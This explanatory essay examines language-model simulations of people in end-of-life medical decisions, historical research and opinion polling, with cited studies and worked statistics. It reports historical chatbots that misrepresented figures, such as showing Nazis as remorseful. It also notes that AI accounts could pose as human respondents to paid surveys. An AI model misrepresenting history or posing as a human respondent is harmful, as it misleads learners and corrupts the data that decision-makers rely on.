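The best-known estimate of surrogates' accuracy comes from *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), which combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said whether they would want a treatment such as resuscitation if they had various hypothetical illnesses, and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them, or if the two had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand.

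The 68 per cent needs a baseline, just as a simulation's score does. In *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences*, Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) found that predicting the most common choice for every patient was about as accurate as asking the surrogates the patients had chosen. A relative may know a patient well and still predict their choices about life-sustaining treatment no better than this baseline.

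This research led Rid and Wendler to propose a patient preference predictor in 2014, a statistical model that would use a large survey of what people want to estimate a patient's choice from traits such as age and sex. Like a demographic simulation, it would give the same prediction for everyone with the same traits. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence*, compares relying on it to a problem in law. If 80 per cent of the people in a stadium got in without paying, it seems wrong to hold one of them liable on that figure alone, even though that person probably didn't pay. Taking Dorothy off the ventilator because most women her age would want that is troubling for the same reason.

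Earp, Porsdam Mann, Allen and colleagues (2024) try to answer this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They would fine-tune a language model on material such as the patient's emails, social media posts and records of past treatment decisions, then ask it what the patient would choose. They call the result a kind of digital psychological twin. They argue that predictions based on the patient's own words and values would respect her autonomy better than predictions based on statistics about other people.

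That argument depends on how much the model uses the patient's material. In the new Columbia studies, a long personal record made simulations only slightly more accurate than demographic traits did. If the same is true of decisions about ventilators, the personalised predictor would mostly give a demographic prediction phrased in Dorothy's words, and Sharadin's objection would still apply. Earp and colleagues proposed the predictor but did not test its accuracy, and scores on political attitudes or shopping don't show how well it would predict treatment choices. In a suitable test, researchers would ask patients which treatments they want, put the same questions to their relatives and their simulations, and ask the patients again some months later.

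### Is it enough to beat the relatives?

If relatives are right only 68 per cent of the time, a simulation that is right 73 per cent of the time seems to serve patients better. Refusing to use it because it is imperfect would mean more decisions that patients would have opposed. Relatives might also welcome the help. Wendler and Rid (2011) reviewed how making treatment decisions for others affects surrogates, and found that at least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally, often for months or years.

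The comparison is fair but incomplete, because total accuracy doesn't distinguish between ventilating a patient who would refuse it and withholding the ventilator from one who would want it. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients in Dorothy's position, 60 would want the ventilator and 40 would refuse it.

| | Relatives | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 68 | 73 |
| Would want it, but the prediction is refusal | 12 | 21 |
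| Would refuse it, but the prediction is acceptance | 20 | 6 |
| Predicted refusals that are correct | 63% | 62% |

These hypothetical simulations make fewer mistakes overall, but relying on them would take nine more people off ventilators they wanted. Such mistakes might also be concentrated in certain groups. Columbia's simulations were less accurate for people who attended religious services most or least often, and religion affects what many people want at the end of life. A simulation could therefore be especially likely to predict, wrongly, that a devout patient who wants every possible treatment would refuse it.

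Preferences also change with illness. Healthy people often expect disability to be worse than disabled people find it, so someone who says at 61 that she would never want to depend on others may feel differently at 70, after two years of doing so. Relatives can miss such a change, but a sister who visited last week might notice it. A simulation built from an old interview has no information about the change unless somebody updates the material. The simulations in HugAgent also often missed changes of mind.

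A patient may also care more about who decides for her than about how accurately her preferences are predicted. In *Patients Who Want Their Family and Physician to Make Resuscitation Decisions for Them*, Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000) asked two groups of seriously ill or elderly patients whose judgment should count if they lost the ability to decide. In both groups, more than 70 per cent preferred to leave the decision to their family and doctor rather than have their own stated preferences followed. Overruling such a patient's daughter with a more accurate prediction would go against the patient's wishes. The daughter can also ask the doctors questions, learn that the prognosis has changed, and answer for her decision afterwards.

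Other patients would rather spare their families, and some have no family to ask. People could settle much of this by giving consent in advance. Someone who agrees to an interview for a research project has not agreed to let a simulation influence whether they live or die. But while Dorothy is well, she could read her simulation's answers to a range of medical questions, correct the wrong ones, and state who may consult it and whether her sister may overrule it. The answers she approved would be her own instructions, and doctors could read them without running the simulation. The simulation would still be predicting her wishes in every situation she had not reviewed.

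### How accurate would it have to be?

The answer depends on how doctors would use the prediction. If it only gives the family something to discuss, such as whether Dorothy valued independence more than a longer life, a modest record may be enough, as long as they can check the prediction against what they know of her. Even then, the relatives should give their own views first, because a simulated answer could influence what they remember her saying.

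Withdrawing the ventilator demands much more. Suppose that letting someone die who wanted treatment is four times as bad as treating someone who would have refused it. Doctors should then withdraw treatment only if the probability that she would refuse, *p*, satisfies

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4

So *p* must be above 80 per cent. A predicted refusal in the table is right only 62 or 63 per cent of the time, so neither the sister's guess nor the simulation's would be enough by itself. A simulation could reach 80 per cent if it correctly identified 24 of the 40 patients who would refuse and wrongly predicted refusal for 6 of the 60 who would not. Someone who thinks the first mistake is nine times as bad would need 90 per cent. Doctors can often lower the stakes by keeping the patient on the ventilator for an agreed period to see how she does, which leaves time to learn more about her wishes.

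For a patient without relatives, the simulation has to be compared with whoever would otherwise decide, often a doctor who has never met her. It might predict her wishes much more accurately than that doctor and still be right less than 80 per cent of the time. In that case, its prediction would be a reason to look for her friends and old letters, not to withdraw life support.

When there is a sister, the simulation may be most useful as a second opinion. If her errors and the simulation's were independent, a refusal predicted by both would be right about 80 per cent of the time in this example, while the accuracy of either prediction alone is well below that. But their agreement would be much weaker evidence if the sister supplied most of the source material or read the simulation's answer before giving her own.

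## Can a simulation of a dead person serve as a historical source?

Suppose Dorothy's great-grandmother Clara, also invented, taught school in Ohio and left 300 letters written between 1890 and 1925. A local historian wants to know whether Clara wanted the vote in 1912, when the men of Ohio rejected women's suffrage in a referendum. None of the letters mentions suffrage. The historian asks a simulation built from the letters, and it answers that Clara did want the vote and gives her reasons.

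Historians test a document before they rely on it, a practice called source criticism. They ask where it came from and who has handled it since (its provenance), how close its author was to the events, why the author wrote it, and whether independent sources agree with it. A letter from Clara about the Ohio floods of 1913 might be more reliable because she was there, but less reliable because she wanted to reassure her mother.

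The simulated reply does badly on all four. A company's model generated it in 2026 from her letters and much other text, including a century of later writing about women like her. Nobody can trace a particular sentence to its origin. The reply comes more than a hundred years after the referendum, and its purpose is to answer a question the historian typed. Even corroboration adds little support, because if the reply agrees with a history of the suffrage movement, the model may have been trained on that history.

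In *Deterministic Narrative Gravity*, a 2026 simulation of Iron Age people, one simulated person brought up the Atuatuci, a real tribe that Julius Caesar described, although the material supplied to the model didn't mention them. The paper rightly treats this as a plausible invention that suits the period, not as evidence. The reply about Clara isn't a source on Clara either, but a historian in 2126 could use it to study how language models of the 2020s portrayed Ohio schoolteachers.

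### Nobody can ask her again

Clara can't take a retest like the Stanford participants did. If a simulation matches 65 per cent of the positions in her letters, the other 35 per cent could be the model's errors or her own changes of mind. Comparing two letters she wrote on the same subject in the same month is a rough substitute for a retest, but she may have told her sister something different from what she told the school board.

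Historians also can't ask a dead person follow-up questions. If Clara wrote that the "woman question" bored her, a historian would like to know whether she was tired of the cause or of the people arguing about it. The simulation will answer, and it is easy to mistake its answer for hers. Daniel Dennett could read what a model wrote in his name and reject some of it, but a dead author can't, and Clara's contemporaries can't do it for her. Wilkens (2026) points out in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* that nobody alive can describe from experience what social life was like before about 1930.

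### Later ideas in an earlier voice

An anachronism is something that doesn't belong in the period, such as a television in one of Clara's letters. Language models are prone to anachronism because most of their training text is modern. A model may therefore give Clara knowledge she didn't have, such as the fact that American women would win the vote nationwide in 1920. It may also give her the norms or writing style of a later period.

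Errors of knowledge are the easiest to catch. It is harder to notice when a model gives a dead person today's norms. Almost everyone today thinks women should have the right to vote, so a model will lean towards saying that Clara thought so. Many women in 1912 did think so, so the answer would look plausible even if it were wrong about Clara.

Telling a model to play a historical figure changes its answers more than it appears to change which claims the model internally treats as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested models playing ten historical figures and five types of people from the past. It used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, trained to tell true statements from false ones. The paper applied them to false claims the figure would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels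 through an invisible substance called the aether. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, fine-tuning a model on 300 in-character answers raised these claims' scores by only 0.05. The probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

A simpler test is more relevant to follow-up questions. The researchers had the fine-tuned model state one of the old beliefs, then asked whether it was sure, since many experts disagreed. It stood by the claim only 14 per cent of the time. A more thorough kind of character training raised this to 62 per cent. So a simulated figure may switch to a modern opinion when a historian challenges it, and the historian could mistake this for open-mindedness.

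### Can a model write from within a period?

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, compared three ways to make a model write like an author of 1905 to 1914. The first was to prompt GPT-4o with passages from books of the period, along with the date, and tell it to continue in the same style. A separate model trained to date prose placed most of the results in the twenty-first century, and giving GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one didn't help.

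The second way was to fine-tune the smaller GPT-4o-mini on period passages, which brought the estimated dates very close to those of real books. The third was to train a model from scratch on books published between 1880 and 1914. The output of this model, GPT-1914, also sounded like the period, but the model was tiny and its text often made little sense. For example, one continuation included a warning to photographers that an exposure "must not exceed one second at least".

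Dating by style is a weak test, so the team also asked experts to read answers on subjects that people understood differently then, such as the disease beriberi, which many writers blamed on a fungus. Each expert saw one real passage and three generated ones, and tried to pick the real one. They chose the real passage 56 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent, GPT-4o's 10 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's 4 per cent. Fine-tuning made the answers much more convincing, but the experts could still often tell the difference.

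Newer models do much better. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, built a test of 866 questions from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Some questions ask for a missing phrase or sentence, and others for facts or inferences that a reader of the time could have made. Some test whether the model declines to answer when nobody yet knew the answer. The hardest ask for a new passage from a particular point of view. In one, the model must explain how much Western education in India owed to the British politician Thomas Macaulay, as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have explained it in 1922. Basu's book credits Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote. A British report of 1882, which credits Macaulay, is used as a wrong answer.

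The table gives scores out of 100 for answers the models wrote themselves. The last column shows how closely the prose resembles real writing of the period.

| Model | Missing text | New passages | Knowledge and inference | Resemblance to real prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 88.4 |
| Talkie-1930, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 32.1 |
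| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong context | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 23.7 |

The score on new passages rose from 26 to about 72 in two years, while real period passages average 90. When someone asks GPT-6 Astra for prose from 1884, the dating model usually places the result within four years of that date. But the models exaggerate period style. They make characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and they make women too pious. A simulated Clara might therefore sound more Victorian than the real Clara did.

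The row marked "wrong context" resembles the reshuffling test for simulations of living people. The team gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong descriptions of who was writing and when. Its score for new passages fell from 68 to 54, so it was using the descriptions, but most of the score didn't depend on them. Chronologic mainly tests whether a model can write convincingly like a certain kind of author, such as an Ohio schoolteacher of 1912, which is easier than knowing what one particular schoolteacher thought.

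### Models that have read only old books

Training a model only on old text is an obvious way to try to prevent anachronism. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, a model trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. On the missing-text questions in Chronologic, testers compared the probability each model gave the real answer with the probabilities it gave several wrong ones. The basic version of Talkie gave the real answer the highest probability 39.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for a version trained on modern web pages. However, the table shows that Talkie's own writing is far behind that of the big modern models.

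Even Talkie shows later influence. Its makers' filters missed some documents with wrong dates or modern introductions, and the model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. They also used Claude models to rate its replies and chat with it so that it would learn to converse, and Levine and colleagues accept that this made its behaviour less true to the period.

Talkie's answers also don't reflect a single moment. The historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. When he asked 70 copies about themselves, most answered that they were men, and a surprising number that they lived in London (Breen 2026, *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*). For a question about Clara in 1912, a text from 1925 is also an anachronism. A model trained strictly on text from before the referendum would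 avoid that problem, but if the text included nothing by Clara on the vote, the model's answer would still be a guess based on what other people wrote.

### Chatbots with famous names

Schools and museums already use chatbots that play historical figures. When the Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann tried SchoolAI's Anne Frank chatbot, it avoided blaming the Nazis for her death and suggested learning from the past "instead of focusing on blame", as Wilkins reports in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank*. An app called Historical Figures Chat drew similar complaints in 2023. The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* describes a simulated Henry Ford that misrepresented his antisemitism. Bunk's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History* reports that the app falsely showed dictators and Nazis as sorry for their crimes.

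These are individual conversations that critics chose to publish, some of them with old models, so they don't show how often such chatbots soften the past. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) asked five medium-sized models about 500 contested events in 11 formats, such as a textbook passage or a museum label. This test was more systematic, but it didn't involve role-play. Depending on the model, 11 to 32 per cent of the answers failed to follow the factual account. Very few of those endorsed the false version outright. The most common fault was softening or leaving out the worst facts. Museum labels were among the formats with the highest failure rates.

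A simulated Himmler who regrets everything misleads in a way that a bland museum label does not, because it attributes remorse to a man who did not express it. An accurate simulation would defend his crimes, which no school wants from a chatbot. Companies train their models to be polite and to avoid hateful content, which probably explains much of the softening. This softening makes sense for a homework helper, but it seriously distorts a simulation presented as a historical source.

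Museum designers have found ways to use chatbots that visitors don't need to believe. *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025) describes a fortune-telling Viking sorceress designed for the National Museum of Denmark, and suggests a factory owner who defends terrible working conditions so that visitors will argue back. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) proposes a chatbot of Baron Münchhausen, known for his tall tales, but warns that designers need stronger safeguards the closer the conversation comes to historical fact. Such characters can teach visitors something even when their statements are unreliable, as long as visitors know they are hearing fiction.

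### Recorded answers

Museums can also let visitors question a witness using only recorded answers. For its Dimensions in Testimony project, the USC Shoah Foundation films Holocaust survivors answering about 1,000 questions each and stores every answer as a separate clip. When a visitor asks a question, software turns it into search terms and plays the clip that fits best. Gamber (2025), in *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs*, calls these recordings non-generative and counts more than a dozen museums that use them. At the Illinois Holocaust Museum, the software chooses from 16 to 20 hours of testimony, according to PBS's *How technology helps preserve the testimony of Holocaust survivors*.

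The software can still mislead by playing a clip that doesn't answer the question. A visitor who asks whether a woman forgave the camp guards might see her talk about forgiving a neighbour. But the words are hers, and anyone can check which question she was answering. Foundation staff also review the system's logs for poor matches. A historian can cite the clip and criticise it like any other testimony, bearing in mind that she was speaking decades after the events and for an audience.

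The drawback is that visitors can't get an answer to a question that no interviewer thought to ask. A generative simulation can answer such a question, but it has to invent the answer.

### A test with withheld letters

If a person left enough papers, historians can test a simulation of them on documents it hasn't seen. In Clara's case, an archivist would set aside 60 of the 300 letters before anyone built the simulation. Two readers would list the positions she takes in those 60 letters, such as her view that the town should own its streetcars, and turn each into a question with two possible answers. The simulation would then use the other 240 letters to predict her answers.

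It needs two competitors. One is a historian who has read the same 240 letters and no others. The other is a typical contemporary, meaning the answer that most teachers of Clara's age and region would have given. Nobody surveyed them, so the testers would have to estimate this from other teachers' letters and from the newspapers and journals they read. Suppose these are the results for 100 positions:

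| Predictor | Correct |
|---|---|
| Typical contemporary | 62 |
| Simulation | 70 |
| Historian | 74 |

The simulation seems to have learned something about Clara. But suppose it differed from the typical contemporary on only 24 positions and was right on 16 of them. A set of 24 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 15 per cent of the time, so the testers would need to repeat the exercise with other letter writers before trusting the method. The historian also has the advantage of being able to point to the letters behind each prediction.

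Withholding everything Clara wrote on one subject is a harder and more useful test than withholding letters at random. She may have told two cousins the same thing, and if the archivist withholds only one of those letters, the simulation just has to find the other. The withheld letters must also be new to the model. Chronologic avoided famous authors for this reason, and checked by asking four models to fill in obscure names from its books. The models got none right in 240 attempts. Lincoln's letters are all over the internet, so a simulation of him could only be tested on a newly discovered batch.

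However well they design the test, the testers can score the simulation only on subjects Clara wrote about in letters that survive. The vote doesn't come up in those letters, perhaps because it didn't interest her, because her husband read her post, or because her daughter burned the letters in which she discussed it. Even if the simulation correctly predicted her views on streetcars and schools, that wouldn't show that it can predict her views on subjects missing from the letters.

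### A lead to follow

A simulation that passed the test could still be useful. Suppose it replies that Clara wanted the vote so that women could close the saloons. The historian, who may not have thought of the temperance movement, can now look for her name in the minutes of its local societies. If her name is there, the minutes are the evidence, and the simulation has helped by suggesting where to look, as a colleague might.

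A simulation can also help the historian find gaps in Clara's letters. The historian could ask the model 200 questions, with and without the letters. Where the letters make no difference to the answers, they probably contain little on the subject, although the model may have overlooked something. The historian could then research those subjects in other archives.

The historian can't write that Clara supported women's suffrage and cite the simulation. Historians make educated guesses about people who left no record of their views, so it would be inconsistent to reject a machine's guesses outright. But a careful historian writes "probably" and gives the grounds, so that readers can disagree. A simulation's estimate could be reported the same way, as a probability alongside the simulation's test record, if the test covered that kind of question. It would still be an inference about Clara, so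 the historian should not present it in her voice.

The temptation to fill gaps in the historical record is strongest for people who left almost no trace, such as an enslaved woman who appears once in a ledger. A simulation of her would be based on that one line and otherwise on text written mostly by people unlike her. It would also make the archive look fuller than it is, hiding the fact that nobody recorded what she thought.

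### Rerunning history

The strongest argument for historical simulation is that it could let historians test causes experimentally, which they can't do by rerunning the past. These experiments don't try to recover any one person's views. Underwood and colleagues give the example of the New Woman novels, which may have changed attitudes to marriage around 1900. Researchers could train one model with these novels and another without them, then compare what the two models write about marriage.

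Wilkens compares such simulations to those in climate science, which can be informative without copying the atmosphere perfectly, as long as they are good enough in the respects that matter to the question. Breen considers "Chat with Abraham Lincoln" a ruse, but would like to see a thousand French peasants, artisans and priests, simulated from real court and parish records, debate whether to overthrow the monarchy. The debate might suggest which other outcomes were possible in 1789, though it wouldn't reveal what actually happened.

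This is a much better use than asking what Clara thought, because models reproduce the pattern of a group's answers more reliably than one person's answers. But if the model makes all thousand of them a little too modern, the average will be too modern as well.

Comparing two models avoids part of this problem, since a bias they share may cancel out, but the second model is hard to produce. Wilkens reports that no current method for removing knowledge makes a model behave as if it had never been trained on the text in question. Even a model trained without the New Woman novels would have been trained on the reviews and the later books they influenced. Training both models from scratch on selected books gives a cleaner comparison. GPT-1914 would have cost about $1,440 to train at commercial rates, so small experiments are affordable, but models of that size can barely produce a coherent argument.

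## Can simulated people inform public policy?

The transit agency in Dorothy's county wants to ask voters for a small sales tax to pay for buses. Before drafting the proposal, it would like to know how many residents would support the tax. The agency needs a total for the county, and perhaps separate totals for drivers and bus riders, but it doesn't need to know what Dorothy herself thinks. Simulations that are often wrong about individuals might therefore still be good enough.

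Polling real residents has become difficult because few of them respond, a problem that simulated residents don't have. According to Harvard's Ash Center, 36 per cent of the people phoned by Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, agreed to talk in 1997, but only 6 per cent did by 2018.

### Where silicon sampling came from

The term "silicon sampling" comes from *Out of One, Many* (2023), by Argyle and colleagues. They gave GPT-3 short descriptions of people who had taken part in the American National Election Studies and had it predict how each person voted. According to *AI-generated survey data*, an online summary of this research, the simulated votes correlated 0.90 to 0.94 with the real ones for the elections from 2012 to 2020, but the method failed for independents. The descriptions included each person's party, and most Americans who identify with a party vote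 for its candidate, so party alone would have predicted most of these votes, though not those of independents.

Critics soon found other problems. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers with Pew surveys. Every human group they examined was more representative of the public than any of the models, and training on human feedback, which helps turn a text predictor into an assistant, made the models less representative. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rate social and political groups as survey respondents would. The average ratings could look right even when ChatGPT misjudged how ratings varied with respondents' characteristics, such as how much warmer older people feel towards a group than younger people do. *AI-generated survey data* reports that 48 per cent of these relationships were wrong, and some were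 reversed.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) objected to simulating people from identity labels. A model told to answer as a blind person, for example, tends to write what sighted people imagine a blind person would say. It also makes members of a group too similar, a problem they call flattening. Most of these studies used models that are now very old, so their figures are out of date, but researchers testing newer models still find similar errors.

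### Right about the county, wrong about its people

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published by Pew in September 2026, Smith and colleagues gave models profiles of individual people and compared the simulated survey results with those of high-quality opinion polls. The simulations estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The team also examined topical questions, factual knowledge and how results varied between models. Pew has no commercial interest in selling simulations, but its work depends on interviewing people.

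In their chapter on how well synthetic samples replicate public opinion, Smith and colleagues report that the simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A poll of the whole county might not reveal such errors. Suppose half the adults in Dorothy's county are drivers and half are bus riders.

| | Real support for the tax | Simulated support |
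|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 40% | 10% |
| Bus riders | 60% | 90% |
| Whole county | 50% | 50% |

The simulated total is exactly right because the two errors cancel. But the agency would conclude that campaigning among drivers was hopeless, even though four in ten of them already support the tax.

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, found a similar pattern. In the first study in its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, simulated samples came within four percentage points of the real result on frequently asked political questions, but errors within subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest groups. Verasight would lose business if simulations worked well, so its results deserve some caution.

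University research has reached similar conclusions, however. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models' answers with those in ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. They were least accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work.

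Ratto's results also qualify Pew's. Depending on the topic, the models exaggerated the differences between groups or shrank them. On some questions about access to services and other everyday experiences, they erased differences that the surveys had found. A model could therefore mislead a transit agency in both directions, by overstating how much drivers and bus riders disagree about taxes and understating how much harder it is for bus riders to reach a clinic. The agency couldn't fix this by shrinking every simulated difference by the same amount.

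### New questions

Simulated totals are most accurate on questions that pollsters ask often. Morris, Leff and Enns report four experiments for Verasight in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it missed by as much as 12.8 points. Newer models and combinations of models didn't improve accuracy.

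Models may do well on familiar questions, such as the president's approval rating, because their training text contains earlier polls. Anyone can look up those polls, so a simulation adds little. Policymakers more often ask about specific proposals that no one has polled, such as a half-cent tax for buses in one county.

Elections are a good test because nobody knows the result beforehand. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated polls with averages of real polls published the same day in 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two main candidates was 8.3 points for the simulated polls and 6.4 for the averages (errors were squared before averaging, so big misses count more). Fourteen races are too few to settle which method is better, but the simulations did not show an advantage that would justify replacing polls.

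A study of Electric Twin, a commercial product, provides some evidence in favour of simulation, according to a report by the marketing news site CMOtech UK. The economic psychologist Michael Muthukrishna said that its simulated respondents landed within the same range as real people on most of the questions tested. That could be useful for early market research. But human samples can differ from one another by several points, so a simulated answer within their range may still be on the wrong side of 50 per cent. The study suggests using simulations for exploratory work before a larger human study.

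### Why good averages say little about individuals

Simulations can get the average opinion right even if they contain no information about who holds which opinion. They can also rank people correctly while getting the average wrong.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt, Tang and Joseph used released predictions from Twin-2K-500 for 12 experiments, each with two groups of participants who saw different versions of a question. One experiment tested framing, where describing the same choice differently changes what people choose. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the simulations' answers by 0.94, so the simulations did well on the average effect. But the correlation between simulated and real answers within each group was only 0.003, so the simulations contained almost no information about which people would respond more strongly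 than others.

In an experiment on how people respond to proportions, the simulations had the highest correlation of the 12, at 0.26, but their average effect was in the wrong direction. A policymaker who needs only the average would prefer the framing simulations. Someone who can also interview some real people may prefer the proportion simulations, because the interviews can correct the average.

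### Correcting simulations with real answers

The agency can use both simulations and real people. Suppose 10,500 residents have filled in a long questionnaire about their lives and travel, so a builder can simulate all of them. The agency asks a random 500 of them about the new tax and simulates everyone's answer. Comparing the real and simulated answers for those 500 shows how far off the simulations are.

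The method for combining the two is called prediction-powered inference. For an average, it is

estimate = λ × S + (H − λ × s)

Here *S* is the average simulated answer of the 10,000 people the agency did not ask, *H* is the average real answer of the 500, and *s* is the average simulated answer of the same 500. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much the simulations count.

Suppose the simulations put support at 66 per cent among the 10,000 and 64 per cent among the 500, but only 57 per cent of the 500 really support the tax. With full weight on the simulations, the estimate is

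66 + (57 − 64) = 59 per cent

The simulations were seven points too favourable among the people the agency surveyed, so the formula subtracts seven points. The estimate is 58 per cent with a weight of 0.5 and 57 per cent with a weight of 0, when the simulations have no effect and the estimate is just the survey result.

This removes a consistent error of any size. If the simulations were 30 points too favourable, 30 points would be taken off. But a survey of 500 people without simulations has no such error, so adding simulations is worthwhile only if it makes the estimate more precise, meaning that the estimate would vary less if the agency drew a different 500 people.

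The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between simulated and real answers. With the best choice of λ, *n* human answers and *N* further simulated ones,

share of variance removed = ρ² ÷ (1 + n/N)

value in human answers = n ÷ (1 − share of variance removed)

With unlimited simulations, *n/N* shrinks to zero and the share removed is simply ρ². These are the most that 500 real answers could then be worth:

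| Correlation | Equivalent number of human answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 505 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 521 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 667 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 980 | 96% |

If an agency surveys 500 residents and the simulated answers correlate with the real ones at 0.2, close to the average in the new Columbia studies, adding a million simulated residents helps about as much as surveying 21 more real ones. Even a simulation that captured everything stable in each person's answers would not make the survey unnecessary, because the agency would still need real answers to check the simulations, and those answers contain noise. On questions where the correlation can't exceed 0.78, such a simulation would make the 500 real answers worth about 1,280.

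Simulations can also cost more than the human answers they replace. At the prices in the Stanford study, 21 additional human answers would cost about $2.50, while simulating 10,000 people would cost about $33. At a correlation of 0.5, the simulations would replace about $19 worth of answers. But those prices are for asking one more question of people who are already taking a survey. Recruiting new people costs much more, so simulations make more financial sense for groups that are expensive to reach.

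The correction also requires the 500 real answers to come from a representative sample of people. If residents who dislike taxes refuse to answer, the simulations will be corrected towards the wrong figure. In paid online surveys that anyone can join, some respondents may be programs. Pew Research Center calculates that five AI accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at a dollar per survey, could earn $30,000 a month. Pew invites people to its own surveys at random and limits each to one account, so a cheat would earn about $22 a month. An agency that bought its human sample from a careless supplier might correct its simulations using answers that also came from a language model.

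### How many interviews could be saved?

Wang, Hunt and colleagues call predictions statistically substitutable if they can replace some human answers without making the result less precise or less valid. This depends on how the predictions are used, so the same simulations may be substitutable for one question but not for another.

In the 12 experiments, the median correlation within groups was 0.028, and ten of the correlations were below 0.10. Even in the best case, unlimited simulations would have been equivalent to only 7 per cent more participants. The team then considered a study that had recruited 90 per cent of its planned participants. Simulations could make up for the rest only with a correlation of about 0.32. The team tested this 500 times for each experiment at its actual size, drawing different participants each time, and the simulations never made up for the missing participants.

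Those experiments may have been unusually hard, because many concerned quirks of judgment that have little to do with a person's record. The team therefore added an easier case where party is obviously relevant, a study of how Democrats and Republicans feel about each other and how they think the other side feels about them. The highest average correlation among six models was still only 0.22, for GPT-5.4, and the largest potential saving was again about 7 per cent. Richer profiles didn't reliably help. Models released since might do better, although in one of the three model families tested, the newer version had a slightly lower correlation than the older one.

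Real answers helped much more with correcting the averages than with reducing the number of interviews needed. With 500 real answers, GPT-5.4's average distance from the human result fell from 26.5 to 3.7 points, but Llama 4 Scout's stayed at about 29 points however many answers the team used. In this exercise, the team learned the correction from one set of people and applied it to another, which is risky because the simulations' errors may differ between the two. An agency that corrects its simulations with a national survey is assuming that the errors are the same for Ohio bus riders as for everyone else.

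Simulations are likely to help more when the new question is close to the source material. In the German panel, where the held-out questions came from the same survey as the record, correlations of 0.50 to 0.59 would make 500 real answers as informative as 670 to 770 at best. A statistical office that repeats similar questions every year might save money this way. The transit agency should not count on such savings, because nobody has asked its question before.

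### Simulated presidents, judges and senators

Governments also want to know what particular people will do, and a simulation of one person can't rely on errors canceling out across many people. *The New York Times* reported in January 2025 that the CIA had built a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. An analyst preparing for a negotiation could have the chatbot play the other side, as officials have long done with colleagues. For that purpose, it would only have to raise objections worth preparing for.

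Using a simulation to predict whether a president will sign a treaty is much harder to justify. Major decisions are rare, so testers can't easily build a record of the simulation's accuracy for one leader. The source material is also poor, because staff write many of a leader's speeches and aim them at an audience. A president who is bluffing in public will sound just as determined in the simulation. A government that knew about such simulations could also publish statements to skew them.

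Judges make more decisions, and their votes are public. In *Blind Judgement*, Hamilton (2023) trained nine small models on the opinions of nine US Supreme Court justices and tested them on 96 real cases. The simulated court did better than random guessing, but so would always predicting reversal, because the Court overturns the lower court's ruling in roughly two-thirds of the cases it decides. A conventional statistical model by Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) correctly predicted 70 per cent of the Court's decisions over almost two centuries, using only information available before each one.

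Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) simulated the members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee at their July 2025 meeting and examined how political pressure might affect their votes. Financial markets usually anticipate the committee's decision, so a simulation that gets the interest rate right has to be compared with market prices. Predicting who dissents would be more impressive, and two governors dissented that July. But one meeting can't establish a track record, and nobody can check simulated votes in a scenario that never happened.

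Some studies of simulated legislators don't compare the simulations with real votes. Baker and Azher (2024) simulated debates among members of the Senate Intelligence Committee and reported that the discussions were realistic and sometimes led to bipartisan solutions. Even if the debates are realistic, the simulated senators may vote differently from the real ones.

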